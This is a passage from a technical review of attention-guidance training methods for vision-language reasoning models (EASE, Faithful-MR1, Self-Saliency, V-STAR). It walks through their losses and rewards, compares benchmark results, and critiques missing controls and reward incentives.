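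*Attend to Evidence* uses several models to box the visual evidence for each answer. GPT-4.1-mini lists the visible objects that support the answer, Grounding DINO and Qwen3.5-27B locate them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite checks each box. Three master's students who had no other part in the project audited 1,000 examples. They judged 95.3% of the boxes valid and found that 97.8% of the examples had enough boxed evidence to verify the answer.

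These annotators already know the answer when they mark evidence. To find the only red cup on a crowded table, a model may have to attend to every cup, but an annotator needs to box only the red one. Questions about absent objects are a greater problem for work on hallucination. If the correct answer to "Is there a dog?" is no, there is no dog to box, and GPT-4.1-mini is instructed to return an empty list when it can't locate any evidence.

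A misplaced box teaches a model to attend to one part of the image while writing about another. *Attend to Evidence* measured the effect on Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on three benchmarks, which were HallusionBench, a visual search test and a set of school science and mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 81.8% with the original boxes and 81.2% with half of them shifted slightly. It fell to 76.2% with boxes of the right size in random places, below the 79.6% of a model trained without attention guidance. On HallusionBench alone, the score was 74.1% with the original boxes, 69.3% with random boxes and 71.3% without guidance. The random boxes serve as a shuffled-target control and show that the location of the boxes matters.

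### Anchoring attention in a Focus token

The first stage of *Faithful-MR1*, called anchoring, applies the cross-entropy loss given earlier to the Focus token, where the model should gather the relevant evidence. Here $s$ is the part of the token's attention that falls inside the boxes, out of everything it can attend to, including the text. With the target $\tau=0.8$, a head that puts 30% of its attention in the boxes has a loss of

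$$-0.8\ln 0.3-0.2\ln 0.7\approx 1.03 .$$

The loss falls to its minimum of 0.50 at $s=0.8$ and rises again to 0.64 at $s=0.95$, so the method also penalizes attention that is too concentrated. To see how hard the loss pulls, let $u$ be the log of the ratio $s/(1-s)$. An update changes $u$ by raising or lowering the scores inside the boxes relative to those outside, and

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial u}=s-\tau .$$

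At 30% this derivative is −0.5, and at 75% it is −0.05. The trainer averages the loss over the heads in the last four layers, multiplies the average by 0.1 and adds the result to the usual fine-tuning loss on the response.

Later tokens can use the evidence in the Focus token only in layers above the one that added it, so they cannot use anything the last layer computes at this position. Training the last layer's attention can therefore affect the reasoning trace only by changing parameters that the other tokens share. Some of the benefit may come from this general shift in attention rather than from evidence stored in the token.

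### Rewarding attention where the image matters

The reinforcing stage uses the boxes differently. For each rollout, the trainer runs the model over the same text twice, once with the full image and once with the boxed regions masked. If $p_t$ and $\tilde p_t$ are the two sets of probabilities for the token at position $t$, its dependence on the image is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_t=\sum_w p_t(w)\ln\frac{p_t(w)}{\tilde p_t(w)} .$$

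Suppose the model gives "40" a probability of 0.9 when the labels are visible and 0.2 when they are hidden. If we treat all other words as one alternative, $D_t$ is about 1.15. For the "180" in "the angles sum to 180°", the probability might fall only from 0.98 to 0.97, making $D_t$ about 0.002. Tokens with a high $D_t$ count as vision-dependent.

The trainer then divides the average attention that vision-dependent tokens give to the image by the average for the other tokens. If these averages are 0.12 and 0.05, the ratio is 2.4, which exceeds the threshold of 2, so the rollout gets an attention reward of 1 if its answer is correct. If they are 0.09 and 0.05, the ratio is 1.8 and the reward is 0. Averages of 0.06 and 0.025 would also give 2.4, so the reward depends on the contrast between the two groups of tokens, not on how much attention the image gets overall. It also doesn't depend on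 where in the image the attention lands. In this stage, the boxes determine which words should draw on the image but are no longer a target for attention.

*Faithful-MR1* computes separate advantages for the answer and attention rewards and adds them, with a weight of 0.3 on attention in the 7-billion-parameter model. If two of the three correct rollouts in the earlier group of eight pass the threshold, their advantage rises from +1.29 to +1.81, and the third's falls to +1.12. The separate calculation matters most on easy questions. If all eight rollouts are correct and four pass, those four get an advantage of +0.3 and the rest get −0.3. Adding the rewards before normalizing would have made these +1 and −1, so a correct answer could have received a strong penalty for its attention pattern.

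*Faithful-MR1* presents this reward as a way to improve faithful use, but the connection is indirect. The second pass masks the image but keeps the earlier text. Once a trace contains "angle A is 40°", the model can copy the 40 into "180 − 40 − 60" without the drawing, so the number in the subtraction may have a low $D_t$. The test mainly picks out the words where the model first reads a fact from the image, rather than those where it later uses or drops that fact.

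### Results and the effect of each stage

All the trained models below started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used the same data. VPPO, a rival method, gives more weight to image-dependent tokens in the update. The overall score is an average over seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics | MMMU-Pro | HallusionBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 34.3 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
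| GRPO | 45.8 | 36.6 | 69.3 | 47.9 |
| VPPO | 47.5 | 37.8 | 70.8 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 46.7 | 37.8 | 69.1 | 48.6 |
| Anchoring, then GRPO | 47.3 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 49.2 |
| Both stages | 49.9 | 39.7 | 69.8 | 51.3 |

The full method scored 3.4 points higher overall than GRPO and 4.1 points higher in mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples accounts for 0.7 points of the overall gain, the Focus token and its loss for 0.6, and the attention reward for 2.1. Guidance showed no sign of harming reasoning in these results.

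They also provide little evidence that it reduced hallucination. Its HallusionBench score was only half a point above GRPO's and a point below VPPO's. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, put the standard error of a single score on this benchmark at about 1.6 points, so the order of the three methods could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from GRPO alone. The 3-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with its mathematics score rising from 36.0 under GRPO to 41.6 and its HallusionBench score from 67.2 to 68.0.

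*Faithful-MR1* reports no run with scrambled boxes, so the table shows that the attention reward helped, but not that its benefit depends on masking the right regions.

### Too much guidance

The strength of the guidance also matters. *Faithful-MR1* varied the two weights for the 3-billion-parameter model and measured robustness on DynaMath, which presents each mathematics problem in ten visual variants. Robustness is the share of problems solved in all ten variants, divided by average accuracy.

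In the anchoring stage, robustness was 32.6 without the attention loss. A weight of 0.1 raised it to 35.9, but a weight of 0.3 lowered it below 32.6. In the reinforcing stage, a weight of 0.1 raised it from 36.1 without the loss to 37.7, but a weight of 1 lowered it below 36.1. The researchers used the best weights for their main results at this size. DynaMath is one of the seven benchmarks in those results, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. Robustness is also a ratio, so it can rise when average accuracy falls.

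EASE has a similar limit. Moderate weights improved visual search and POPE, while very large ones reduced accuracy.

### Stating a fact and using it

*Faithful-MR1* measured faithful use on 788 responses per model to MathVerse problems that put the information in the figure. Gemini-3-Flash listed the visual facts that each solution needs and checked how each response handled them. Perception coverage is the share of these facts that the response states correctly. Faithful use is the share of those correctly stated facts that the derivation then relies on, with the right value and no later contradiction.

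| Model | Correct answers | Perception coverage | Faithful use | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.5% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VPPO | 41.9% | 65.1% | 62.9% | 382 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with both stages | 45.1% | 61.3% | 66.7% | 325 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 41.4% | 70.2% | 54.3% | 526 |
| Vision-SR1-7B | 41.8% | 74.6% | 49.4% | 597 |

Vision-SR1, which learned to describe the image before reasoning, states the most facts but uses only half of them. In one problem, it correctly read an angle as 55° but then used 125° for the same angle in its derivation. Perception-R1 read a 65° label correctly and worked out the right answer, 50°, but gave 130° as its final answer. A reward for accurate descriptions would not have prevented either mistake.

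The evidence that faithful use determines accuracy is weaker. VPPO raised accuracy by 15 points without changing coverage or faithful use. Multiplying coverage by faithful use gives the share of essential facts that a model both states correctly and uses, which is 41% both for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and after both stages of guidance. The guided model leaves out facts that it would have stated but not used, and its responses are correspondingly shorter. The table also has no row for plain GRPO, which might have had the same effect.

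The scoring depends heavily on Gemini-3-Flash, which also drew the training boxes. A derivation can also use a visual fact properly and still contain bad reasoning. In a problem with a 70° angle, the guided model reached the correct answer of 55°, but its stated reason for adding a triangle's three angles was that they lie on a straight line.

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested a related gap more directly. They inserted one false visual statement at the start of the reasoning trace, such as the wrong colour for a cap, and had ten open-weight models continue the trace with the image still available. For each model, they counted only questions it had answered correctly both without an inserted statement and with a true one.

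On photographs, the models kept 94% accuracy with a neutral opening sentence but answered correctly only 50% of the time with the false statement. They did no better on questions they had otherwise answered with near certainty. When a text description replaced the image, they recovered from the false statement 86% of the time. With images, they recovered more often on charts (69%) and mathematics problems rendered as images (78%) than on photographs.

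When models accepted the false claim, they still attended to the object but almost never questioned the claim in their reasoning traces. Steering attention during generation did not help either. Fine-tuning on examples of successful recovery did help, even when the false claim was worded differently from those in the training examples. Lyu and colleagues did not test training with boxes, but their results suggest that the right attention pattern is not enough to correct an error once it is in the text. Models rarely correct themselves unprompted. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) reports explicit corrections of an earlier visual statement in 9% of samples from four reasoning models.

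### Guiding correct rollouts with EASE

EASE adds an attention loss to DAPO, the variant of GRPO that *Attend to Evidence* uses as its main baseline. For up to 64 tokens of a response, the trainer takes the attention at one layer, two-thirds of the way up the network, and rescales it so that the weights on the image alone sum to one. With $P^{t}_{\text{model}}$ the result for token $t$, averaged over heads, the loss is

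$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P^{t}_{\text{model}}\,\|\,P\big)=\sum_v P^{t}_{\text{model}}(v)\ln\frac{P^{t}_{\text{model}}(v)}{P(v)} .$$

With the six-token box around "40°", the loss is about 2.2 when attention is spread evenly over the image and 9.2 when it all goes to one distant background token. The small uniform share in the target limits the loss to this maximum. Without that share, a single stray token could dominate the update.

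The loss applies only to rollouts with a correct answer. About 47% of rollouts qualified during training, and 92% of groups had at least one that did. This excludes attention patterns that led to a wrong answer, but it also means a group gets no guidance when all its rollouts fail. Because the model improved during training, 78.5% of groups still received some guidance on questions that the initial model never solved in eight attempts. EASE scored 3.4 points higher than DAPO on those questions, compared with 1.6 points higher on the easiest ones.

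The following scores are percentages, and the average covers 11 benchmarks:

| Model | Training | POPE | HallusionBench | MathVista | MathVerse (vision) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 87.3 | 56.0 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EASE | 87.9 | 57.2 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | DAPO | 89.5 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | EASE | 90.8 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 78.8 |
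| Qwen3-VL-8B | DAPO | 89.1 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | EASE | 89.6 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 69.7 | 80.9 |

EASE beat DAPO on every benchmark with every model. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 4.2 points on HallusionBench and were about a point or less on POPE, where scores were already high. Taken at face value, these results match the aim of attention guidance, since hallucination fell and mathematical accuracy rose.

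The gains depend on several design choices. The next table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B on the three benchmarks used to test misplaced boxes:

| Version | HallusionBench | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| EASE | 74.1 | 81.8 |
| Without the uniform share | 72.0 | 79.8 |
| Boxes with hard edges | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Layer a quarter of the way up | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| Guidance for all rollouts | 71.0 | 78.4 |
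| Last layer | 70.8 | 78.1 |
| DAPO, no guidance | 71.3 | 79.6 |

Four of these changes lower the average below that of unguided training. One of them is guiding every rollout, even though the boxes are just as accurate when the answer is wrong.

*Attend to Evidence* also evaluated reasoning traces, which benchmark scores don't cover. GPT-5.4-mini compared pairs of responses in which EASE and DAPO had both reached the right answer, without being told which method produced which response. It preferred EASE in 83.3% of pairs and DAPO in 5.2%. Each verdict combined the accuracy of the visual claims with the quality of the reasoning, so these percentages don't measure how much EASE reduced false statements.

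A masking test provides better evidence that the trained model relies on the boxed regions. On 1,000 new questions, masking those regions lowered EASE's accuracy from 82.3% to 10.9% and DAPO's from 79.0% to 19.6%. Masking an equally large region elsewhere lowered each model's accuracy by only about 6 points. Suppressing attention to the boxed regions at the supervised layer, with the image intact, lowered EASE's accuracy by just 7.9 points. Much of the information must therefore reach the answer through other layers.

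The model still makes some errors when it attends to the right place. In a visual illusion with two grey boxes, it attended to both but judged the right-hand one smaller because the blue squares around it were smaller. In a geometry problem, it correctly found a central angle of 54° but then gave the angle at the circumference the same value instead of half that.

### Testing EASE again

*Attend to Evidence* came with code but without its boxes or a trained model. Berger and colleagues therefore trained EASE again on Qwen3-VL-8B, with the human-annotated boxes that Gong and colleagues had used. They compared it with several methods, all starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, on 25 benchmarks:

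| Training | HallusionBench | POPE | MathVista | MathVerse | WeMath | Mean of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 59.7 | 87.4 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 68.6 | 62.7 |
| Answer and format rewards | 57.1 | 88.2 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 74.3 | 63.5 |
| EASE | 62.6 | 88.5 | 70.0 | 50.4 | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| *Saliency-R1* | 58.3 | 88.5 | 71.0 | 49.5 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Self-Saliency | 55.7 | 88.9 | 70.4 | 50.9 | 75.5 | 64.3 |

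In this comparison, the model trained with EASE scored 5.5 points higher on HallusionBench than the one trained on answers and format alone, but lower on all three mathematical benchmarks in the table, by 3.2 points on WeMath. Part of the difference may come from the software, because EASE ran in a different training framework from the other methods. Within its own framework, EASE beat DAPO by 2.5 points on natural-image benchmarks, which agrees with the original report. But DAPO had fallen slightly below the starting checkpoint, so EASE improved on that checkpoint by less than 2.5 points. EASE's HallusionBench score of 62.6 was also no higher than the 63.2 that Qwen3-VL-8B scored before any of this training.

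The last two methods in the table use boxes to compute a reward. Gong and colleagues use a saliency map, which estimates how much each visual token contributes to the answer, and reward the model according to the fraction of the map inside the box. In their own tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this beat GRPO without the saliency reward by 1.5 points on average over nine benchmarks.

Berger and colleagues propose Self-Saliency, which draws new boxes for each rollout. A separate model locates the objects mentioned in a reasoning step, and the reward is higher when the step's attention falls on them. The average trace shrank from 230 to 150 tokens during training. When the researchers gave the model identical text before and after training, attention to the boxes had not increased in the two heads that determined the reward, though it had risen slightly across their layer. The model had mostly learned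 to write about regions it already attended to, which is possible because no gradient passes from a reward into the attention weights.

This may also explain why poor targets did less harm in their experiments. A fixed rectangle in the centre of every image gave a mean score of 63.4, and boxes drawn from the question alone gave 63.3, both close to the 63.5 without an attention reward. In EASE, where the loss changes attention directly, random boxes lowered scores by several points.

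### Choosing between the two designs

EASE controls where attention falls within the image but not how much the image receives in total, so a response could satisfy it with a very small share of attention on the image. It also gives every sampled token the same target, including tokens such as the "180" that don't depend on the drawing. *Faithful-MR1* is more selective. It applies its box loss only to the Focus token, and its reward distinguishes words that depend on the image from words that don't. However, that reward doesn't require attention to fall on the right region.

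The published scores for EASE and *Faithful-MR1* don't show which works better. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 65.0 on HallusionBench in one study and 52.9 in the other, so the evaluations clearly differ, and the training questions differ too. The supporting evidence also differs, with random boxes and an independent rerun for EASE, and a breakdown by stage and a measure of faithful use for *Faithful-MR1*.

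EASE probably requires less extra computation than *Faithful-MR1*. It needs attention weights from one layer for at most 64 tokens per response, and its loss applies only to correct rollouts. *Faithful-MR1* adds a fine-tuning stage and then a masked pass over every rollout, although such a pass takes much less computation than generating the text. The *Faithful-MR1* experiments ran on 32 AMD MI308X processors. A full run of Self-Saliency took about 46 hours on eight Nvidia H100s, with one of them used only to locate objects.

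The boxes cost little. Annotating roughly 128,000 examples for *Attend to Evidence* cost about $48 in outside fees, or less than a twentieth of a cent each, not counting the models run in-house. Neither method needs boxes after training. Finding questions whose evidence fits in a box is harder, because this requirement excludes many questions about absent objects, overall style or the image as a whole.

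## Rewarding attention to the image when the model is uncertain

*Faithful-MR1* and EASE need a box around the evidence for every training question. Qian and colleagues avoid this requirement in V-STAR (Visual Structural Training with Attention Reinforcement) by rewarding a model for attending to any part of the image, mainly when its next-token prediction is uncertain. They argue that hallucinations begin when the network's middle layers stop using the image, and that a reward for the final answer is too coarse to correct this, so attention guidance should be added.

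### When and where hallucinations begin

The diagnosis comes from reasoning traces for 700 questions from RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, and 1,000 from MathVista. For each generated token, Qian and colleagues compute the entropy of the model's prediction,

$$H_t=-\sum_w p_t(w)\log p_t(w),$$

where $p_t(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next word and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. They count a value above 1.0 as high. With natural logarithms, two equally likely words give 0.69 and three give 1.10, so the threshold corresponds roughly to a choice among three words.

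High entropy is concentrated at transition words such as "however" and "therefore". The paper reports that over 70% of errors come immediately after transitions where the model is uncertain, and that hallucination is three times as likely around them as in ordinary description.

The 70% is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how much of the trace counts as coming after a turning word. Suppose these stretches make up a fraction $f$ of the trace and contain errors at three times the rate of the rest. Their share of all errors is then

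$$\frac{3f}{1+2f},$$

which reaches 70% when $f$ is about 0.44. If both figures describe the same stretches, nearly half of each trace lies close to a turning word, and "after a turning word" is not a very precise location. The paper doesn't define the length of a stretch. It also gives "over 70%" as the share of turning words that have high entropy, which is a different quantity.

Other work supports parts of this account. *Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026) also finds high entropy at turning words and hallucinations in the text that follows, but it shares several authors with the V-STAR paper. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports that entropy falls more sharply with visual grounding in correct traces than in incorrect ones. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) also reports that hallucinations tend to start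 at jumps in entropy, but describes hallucinated traces as relying on the image for a long time without benefit. Rewarding more attention to the image would not help a model that already attends to it but fails to use the information.

To locate the failure within the network, Qian and colleagues compare grounded tokens, which the image supports, with hallucinated ones. The two differ most in layers 11 to 20, where grounded tokens share more information with the image, give it more attention and concentrate that attention on smaller areas. Qian and colleagues don't say whether they matched the tokens by position, which matters because late tokens give the image little attention anyway.

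One example does hold the position fixed. With the same image and the same preceding text, the next word is either "Town", which is correct, or "Sea", which is not. At each layer the researchers measure how unusual the word's hidden state $h$ is compared with those of grounded tokens:

$$D=(h-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the grounded states, and $\lambda I$ is a small correction that makes the matrix safe to invert. The two words have similar distances in the early layers, but the distances diverge after layer 11. This is a single pair of words, and the divergence could equally be a cause or a result of the wrong choice.

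Finally, the diagnosis examined self-correction. The model reflected on its reasoning without prompting in 4 of 63 cases, and corrected itself in 8 of 72 when prompted to reflect. Because the first figure counts attempts and the second counts successes, they don't show how much prompting helped. With only 72 cases, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. Attention to the image also failed to recover when the model wrote phrases such as "Let me check", which Qian and colleagues call pseudo-reflection.

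### From entropy to a reward

For each token, the trainer averages the attention share over layers 11 to 20 to obtain $\bar S_t$. Only tokens with entropy above a threshold can earn the main attention reward, which is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0.40 & \text{if } \bar S_t\ge\tau_{\text{high}},\\ 0.20 & \text{if } \tau_{\text{mid}}\le\bar S_t<\tau_{\text{high}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rollout receives the average of $r_t$ over its uncertain tokens. The published paper gives no values for the two attention thresholds. If they were 0.30 and 0.15, a rollout with three uncertain tokens and attention shares of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 would earn 0.40, 0.20 and 0 for those tokens, an average of 0.20.

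A layer's share counts only if enough visual tokens each receive more than a minimum weight. This excludes attention that falls on only one or two irrelevant patches, but it could also exclude attention focused on a small, useful detail. In the earlier example, the label "40°" covered six visual tokens, so a filter that required ten would reject attention confined to the label.

V-STAR also pays a global bonus for attention over the whole response,

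$$R_{\text{global}}=w\max(0,\ \bar S_{\text{all}}-\mu_{\text{target}}),$$

where $\bar S_{\text{all}}$ is the attention share averaged over all tokens and all layers. The bonus is zero up to the target and then rises in proportion to the excess.

Entropy is an imperfect guide to when a model should attend to the image. It can be high when the model is choosing between "so", "thus" and "therefore", although all three continue the same argument. If the model confidently misreads angle A in the triangle problem as 50°, the token "50" has low entropy, so attention to the image at that token is not rewarded. Even when the choice of an uncertain word changes the reasoning, the reward measures attention at that word, whereas the false statement usually comes in the words after it.

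The averaging also creates some odd incentives. A rollout with no uncertain tokens receives nothing from the main reward, the same as one in which the model ignores the image at every uncertain token. A confident, accurate trace can therefore get a lower reward than a less certain one. A model can also raise its average by avoiding uncertain words late in the trace, where the accumulated text has reduced the image's share of attention. It could do this by ending the trace sooner, without changing how it reads the image.

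### Forced reflection

The other half of V-STAR is meant to make the model check its work. If a response contains a turning word, the trainer sometimes adds an instruction to reflect and lets the model continue. The trainer then removes the instruction and joins the model's text from before and after it.

Suppose the model misreads angle A as 50° and concludes, "Therefore, angle C is 70°." After an instruction to check its answer, it continues, "Wait, the label at A is 40°, so angle C is 80°." The training text omits the instruction, so "Wait" directly follows the wrong answer. The model should therefore learn to check its answer without being told to. *VL-Rethinker* (2025) earlier used a similar technique, appending a rethinking trigger to the end of rollouts.

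V-STAR adds a reward of 0.4 for reflection if three conditions hold. The trainer must have triggered the reflection, a marker such as "Wait" must appear one to three times, and middle-layer attention to the image must average at least $\tau_{\text{mid}}$ over a fixed number of tokens starting at the first marker. The last condition makes this a second attention reward, although Qian and colleagues call it a format reward. The reflection doesn't have to improve the answer. The trainer also triggers reflection at random, so one of two equally good rollouts can earn 0.4 more simply because it received the instruction to reflect.

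Responses that end with a correct answer, whether at the first attempt or after reflection, go into a replay buffer. Alongside reinforcement learning, the model learns to imitate them through an ordinary fine-tuning loss on every token of the joined text. In the triangle example, this loss would make both the correction and the earlier misreading of A as 50° more probable.

### How the reward can change attention

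The total reward for a rollout is the sum of its answer, attention and reflection rewards. As with any attention reward in GRPO, no gradient passes from the reward into the attention weights, so the update makes the words of high-attention rollouts more probable. The model may therefore learn to write text that tends to come with high attention, such as short traces or extra descriptions of the image. The update also changes parameters that attention depends on, so the model may come to attend more to the image while writing the same words, but the update doesn't directly optimize for this. Qian and colleagues describe the reward as reactivating visual attention in the middle layers, which would be this second effect.

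Feeding the model identical text before and after training would separate changes in its attention from changes in what it writes. Berger and colleagues ran this check on Self-Saliency and found that training had mostly changed what the model wrote. The V-STAR paper reports no such check.

It does show that attention changed. In one experiment, visual attention rose as the researchers trained on more of their selected data, especially in the ten tokens after an uncertain point. They present this as validation of the attention reward, but the experiment varied the training data and not the reward. In another, they recorded how far attention fell before a reflection and how far it recovered afterwards, and computed

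$$U=100\times\frac{\text{recovery}}{\text{drop}+\text{recovery}} .$$

V-STAR had a higher score than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which confirms that training can produce a rebound in attention, the behavior that the reflection reward directly reinforces. The higher score is weaker evidence that the model was checking anything, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the model finds an error.

The trained model also scored higher on MathVision than the other reasoning models in the comparison, and its traces were shorter. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that better use of the image makes reasoning more direct. But shorter traces also raise the image's share of attention automatically, so the attention reward may have favoured brevity from the start.

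### Four wrong answers

The attention reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the model produces four rollouts for the triangle problem, all with the wrong answer. Leaving out the global bonus and the reflection reward, their scores might be:

| Trace | Answer | Answer reward | Attention reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads A as 50°, subtracts correctly | 70° | 0 | 0.40 | +1.5 |
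| Misreads B as 50°, subtracts correctly | 90° | 0 | 0.20 | +0.3 |
| Reads both angles correctly, then treats the triangle as equilateral | 60° | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Reads both angles correctly, makes a slip in the subtraction | 90° | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

The mean reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.166, so the first advantage is (0.40 − 0.15)/0.166, or about +1.5. With an outcome reward alone, all four advantages would be zero and the group would have no effect. Here the update comes from attention alone, and it makes both misreadings more probable and both pairs of correct readings less probable.

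A smaller attention reward would not solve the problem. If the rewards were 0.04, 0.02, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, leaving the advantages almost unchanged. Groups with no correct answer are also common on hard questions. If each rollout has a 20% chance of being right, 41% of groups of four will have none.

The model normally learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward, which *VL-Rethinker* calls the vanishing advantages problem. An attention reward makes the rewards differ, so the advantages are no longer zero, but it adds no information about which reasoning was better. Preferring the rollout that attended more to the image is easier to defend when every answer in the group is right than when every answer is wrong.

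When a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness usually determines whether a rollout's advantage is positive or negative. For example, two correct rollouts with rewards of 1.4 and 1.0 and two wrong ones with 0.4 and 0 have advantages of about +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. On easy questions, however, a correct rollout can have a negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct, and all eight earn the full attention reward except for one correct rollout, which earns none. That rollout has an advantage of −0.67, compared with +0.38 under an outcome reward alone.

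When answers are in words, V-STAR can also reward a wrong answer more than a correct one, because it gives partial credit for overlap with the answer key. If the key is "the red cup" and the model hallucinates the colour and answers "the blue cup", it gets 0.67 because two of the three words match. With a full attention reward, the wrong answer gets 1.07 in total, while a correct answer with no attention reward gets 1.

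*Faithful-MR1* prevents these cases by giving its attention reward only for correct answers. In *NAS-PO*, An, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use attention to rescale an advantage that answer correctness has already set, and they add a loss that pulls the model's attention towards the patterns of rollouts with a positive advantage. The rescaled advantage and the added loss are both zero when every answer in a group is wrong, so such a group still produces no update. *NAS-PO* also warns that rewarding the same high-attention rollouts through two channels can create a loop that inflates attention whether or not it is relevant. V-STAR has several such channels, since high attention can earn the main reward, the global bonus and the reflection reward together.

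### Results of each component

All the models in this comparison started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. MMEval-Pro is a multimodal reasoning benchmark. MMHal-Bench grades run from 0 to 6, with higher grades for fewer hallucinations and more informative replies. The other scores are percentages.

| Training | MMEval-Pro | MMHal-Bench | Geometry3K | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 3.50 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
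| Answer reward | 71.3 | 3.81 | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| Attention reward only | 72.9 | 3.92 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Forced reflection only | 72.8 | 3.99 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| Full V-STAR | 73.6 | 4.12 | 68.9 | 72.6 |

Compared with the answer reward, the attention reward raised scores on MMHal-Bench by 0.11, Geometry3K by 4.9 points and RealWorldQA by 2.0. These results show no sign that attention guidance damages reasoning. The evidence on hallucination is much weaker. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so a difference of 0.11 is about 11 grade points in total, and two replies moving from the lowest grade to the highest could account for it. The answer reward alone produced half of V-STAR's total gain on this benchmark.

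Qian and colleagues describe the attention reward as particularly effective against hallucination and forced reflection as especially important for geometry. In their scores, forced reflection helps slightly more with hallucination and the attention reward slightly more with geometry, although the differences are small enough to be chance. The gains from the two components also overlap on Geometry3K, where they add 4.9 and 4.6 points separately but only 6.5 together.

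The table's labels don't make clear which rewards each model was trained with. The paper doesn't specify whether the "attention reward only" version kept the answer reward. If it did, the comparison fairly estimates what the attention reward adds. Otherwise, a model trained without any check on its answers improved more at geometry than one rewarded for correct answers, which would need explaining. The forced reflection version may also include an attention reward, since the reflection reward requires attention to the image.

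The choice of training data also had a clear effect. Training on 24,000 examples whose traces ended in correct answers gave 67.4% on Geometry3K, compared with 65.3% for 24,000 examples chosen at random. The corresponding scores on MMHal-Bench were 3.99 and 3.92.

### Comparison with other reasoning models

Qian and colleagues trained the full method on 40,000 examples and compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and six reasoning models of similar size on 26 benchmarks. V-STAR had the highest score, or tied for it, on 21 of them. The table below includes four of the five exceptions:

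| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-Rethinker | ThinkLite-VL | V-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench | 3.50 | 4.06 | 3.30 | 4.12 |
| HallusionBench | 60.3 | 56.1 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| POPE (adversarial) | 83.1 | 82.8 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| MMVP | 47.3 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| V* (visual search) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 68.8 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| MathVista | 67.8 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
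| MathVerse | 44.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| Geometry3K | 59.2 | 67.7 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| MMK12 (physics) | 45.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |

On HallusionBench, V-STAR scored 2.0 points higher than the untrained model but lower than both ThinkLite-VL and OpenVLThinker, which scored 63.7. On MMVP, which tests whether a model can distinguish visual patterns, no reasoning model beat the untrained one. This may be because more attention to visual tokens cannot recover a detail that the image encoder did not capture.

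ThinkLite-VL is the most informative comparison. It was trained by reinforcement learning alone, on 11,000 examples, yet it averaged 55.2 on the hallucination benchmarks, against 55.6 for V-STAR. This average is crude because it mixes percentages with MMHal-Bench and Bingo scores of about 4, so even a large improvement on either of those two benchmarks barely changes it. POPE also supplies three of the six scores. V-STAR's lead over the next best model is larger in scientific reasoning, at 2.4 points. Since the models were trained on different data, none of these gaps measures the effect of attention guidance.

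The paper also contains inconsistent numbers. The main comparison gives V-STAR 69.4% on Geometry3K, while the table of components gives 68.9%. The printed average for the seven mathematics benchmarks, 52.6, matches the lower figure, and at 68.9% V-STAR would tie with ThinkLite-VL on Geometry3K. For POPE, the main comparison takes one of V-STAR's three scores from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, and the other two from random sampling. Each is the higher of the two available scores, by at most 0.7 points.

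### Missing controls

A trainer could still run a version of the shuffled-target control on V-STAR, even though it has no spatial target to shuffle. One version would compute each rollout's attention reward as usual, then randomly reassign the rewards within the group. This would preserve the size and spread of the rewards but remove their connection to attention. Another would move the reward from uncertain tokens to an equal number of randomly chosen ones, to test whether entropy identifies the right moments to reward attention. A third would reward short traces and ignore attention. The published paper reports none of these controls.

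The random version matters most, because reinforcement learning with random rewards has improved some Qwen models' performance in mathematics. The attention reward also produces updates from groups that would otherwise produce none, which could change the results even if attention were irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues write that attention magnitude "has no intrinsic task direction". In their experiment, VAttnPO averaged 73.5 on six image benchmarks and GRPO averaged 71.0. As a control, they scrambled the positions in the attention reference, and VAttnPO's average fell to 70.5, below GRPO's.

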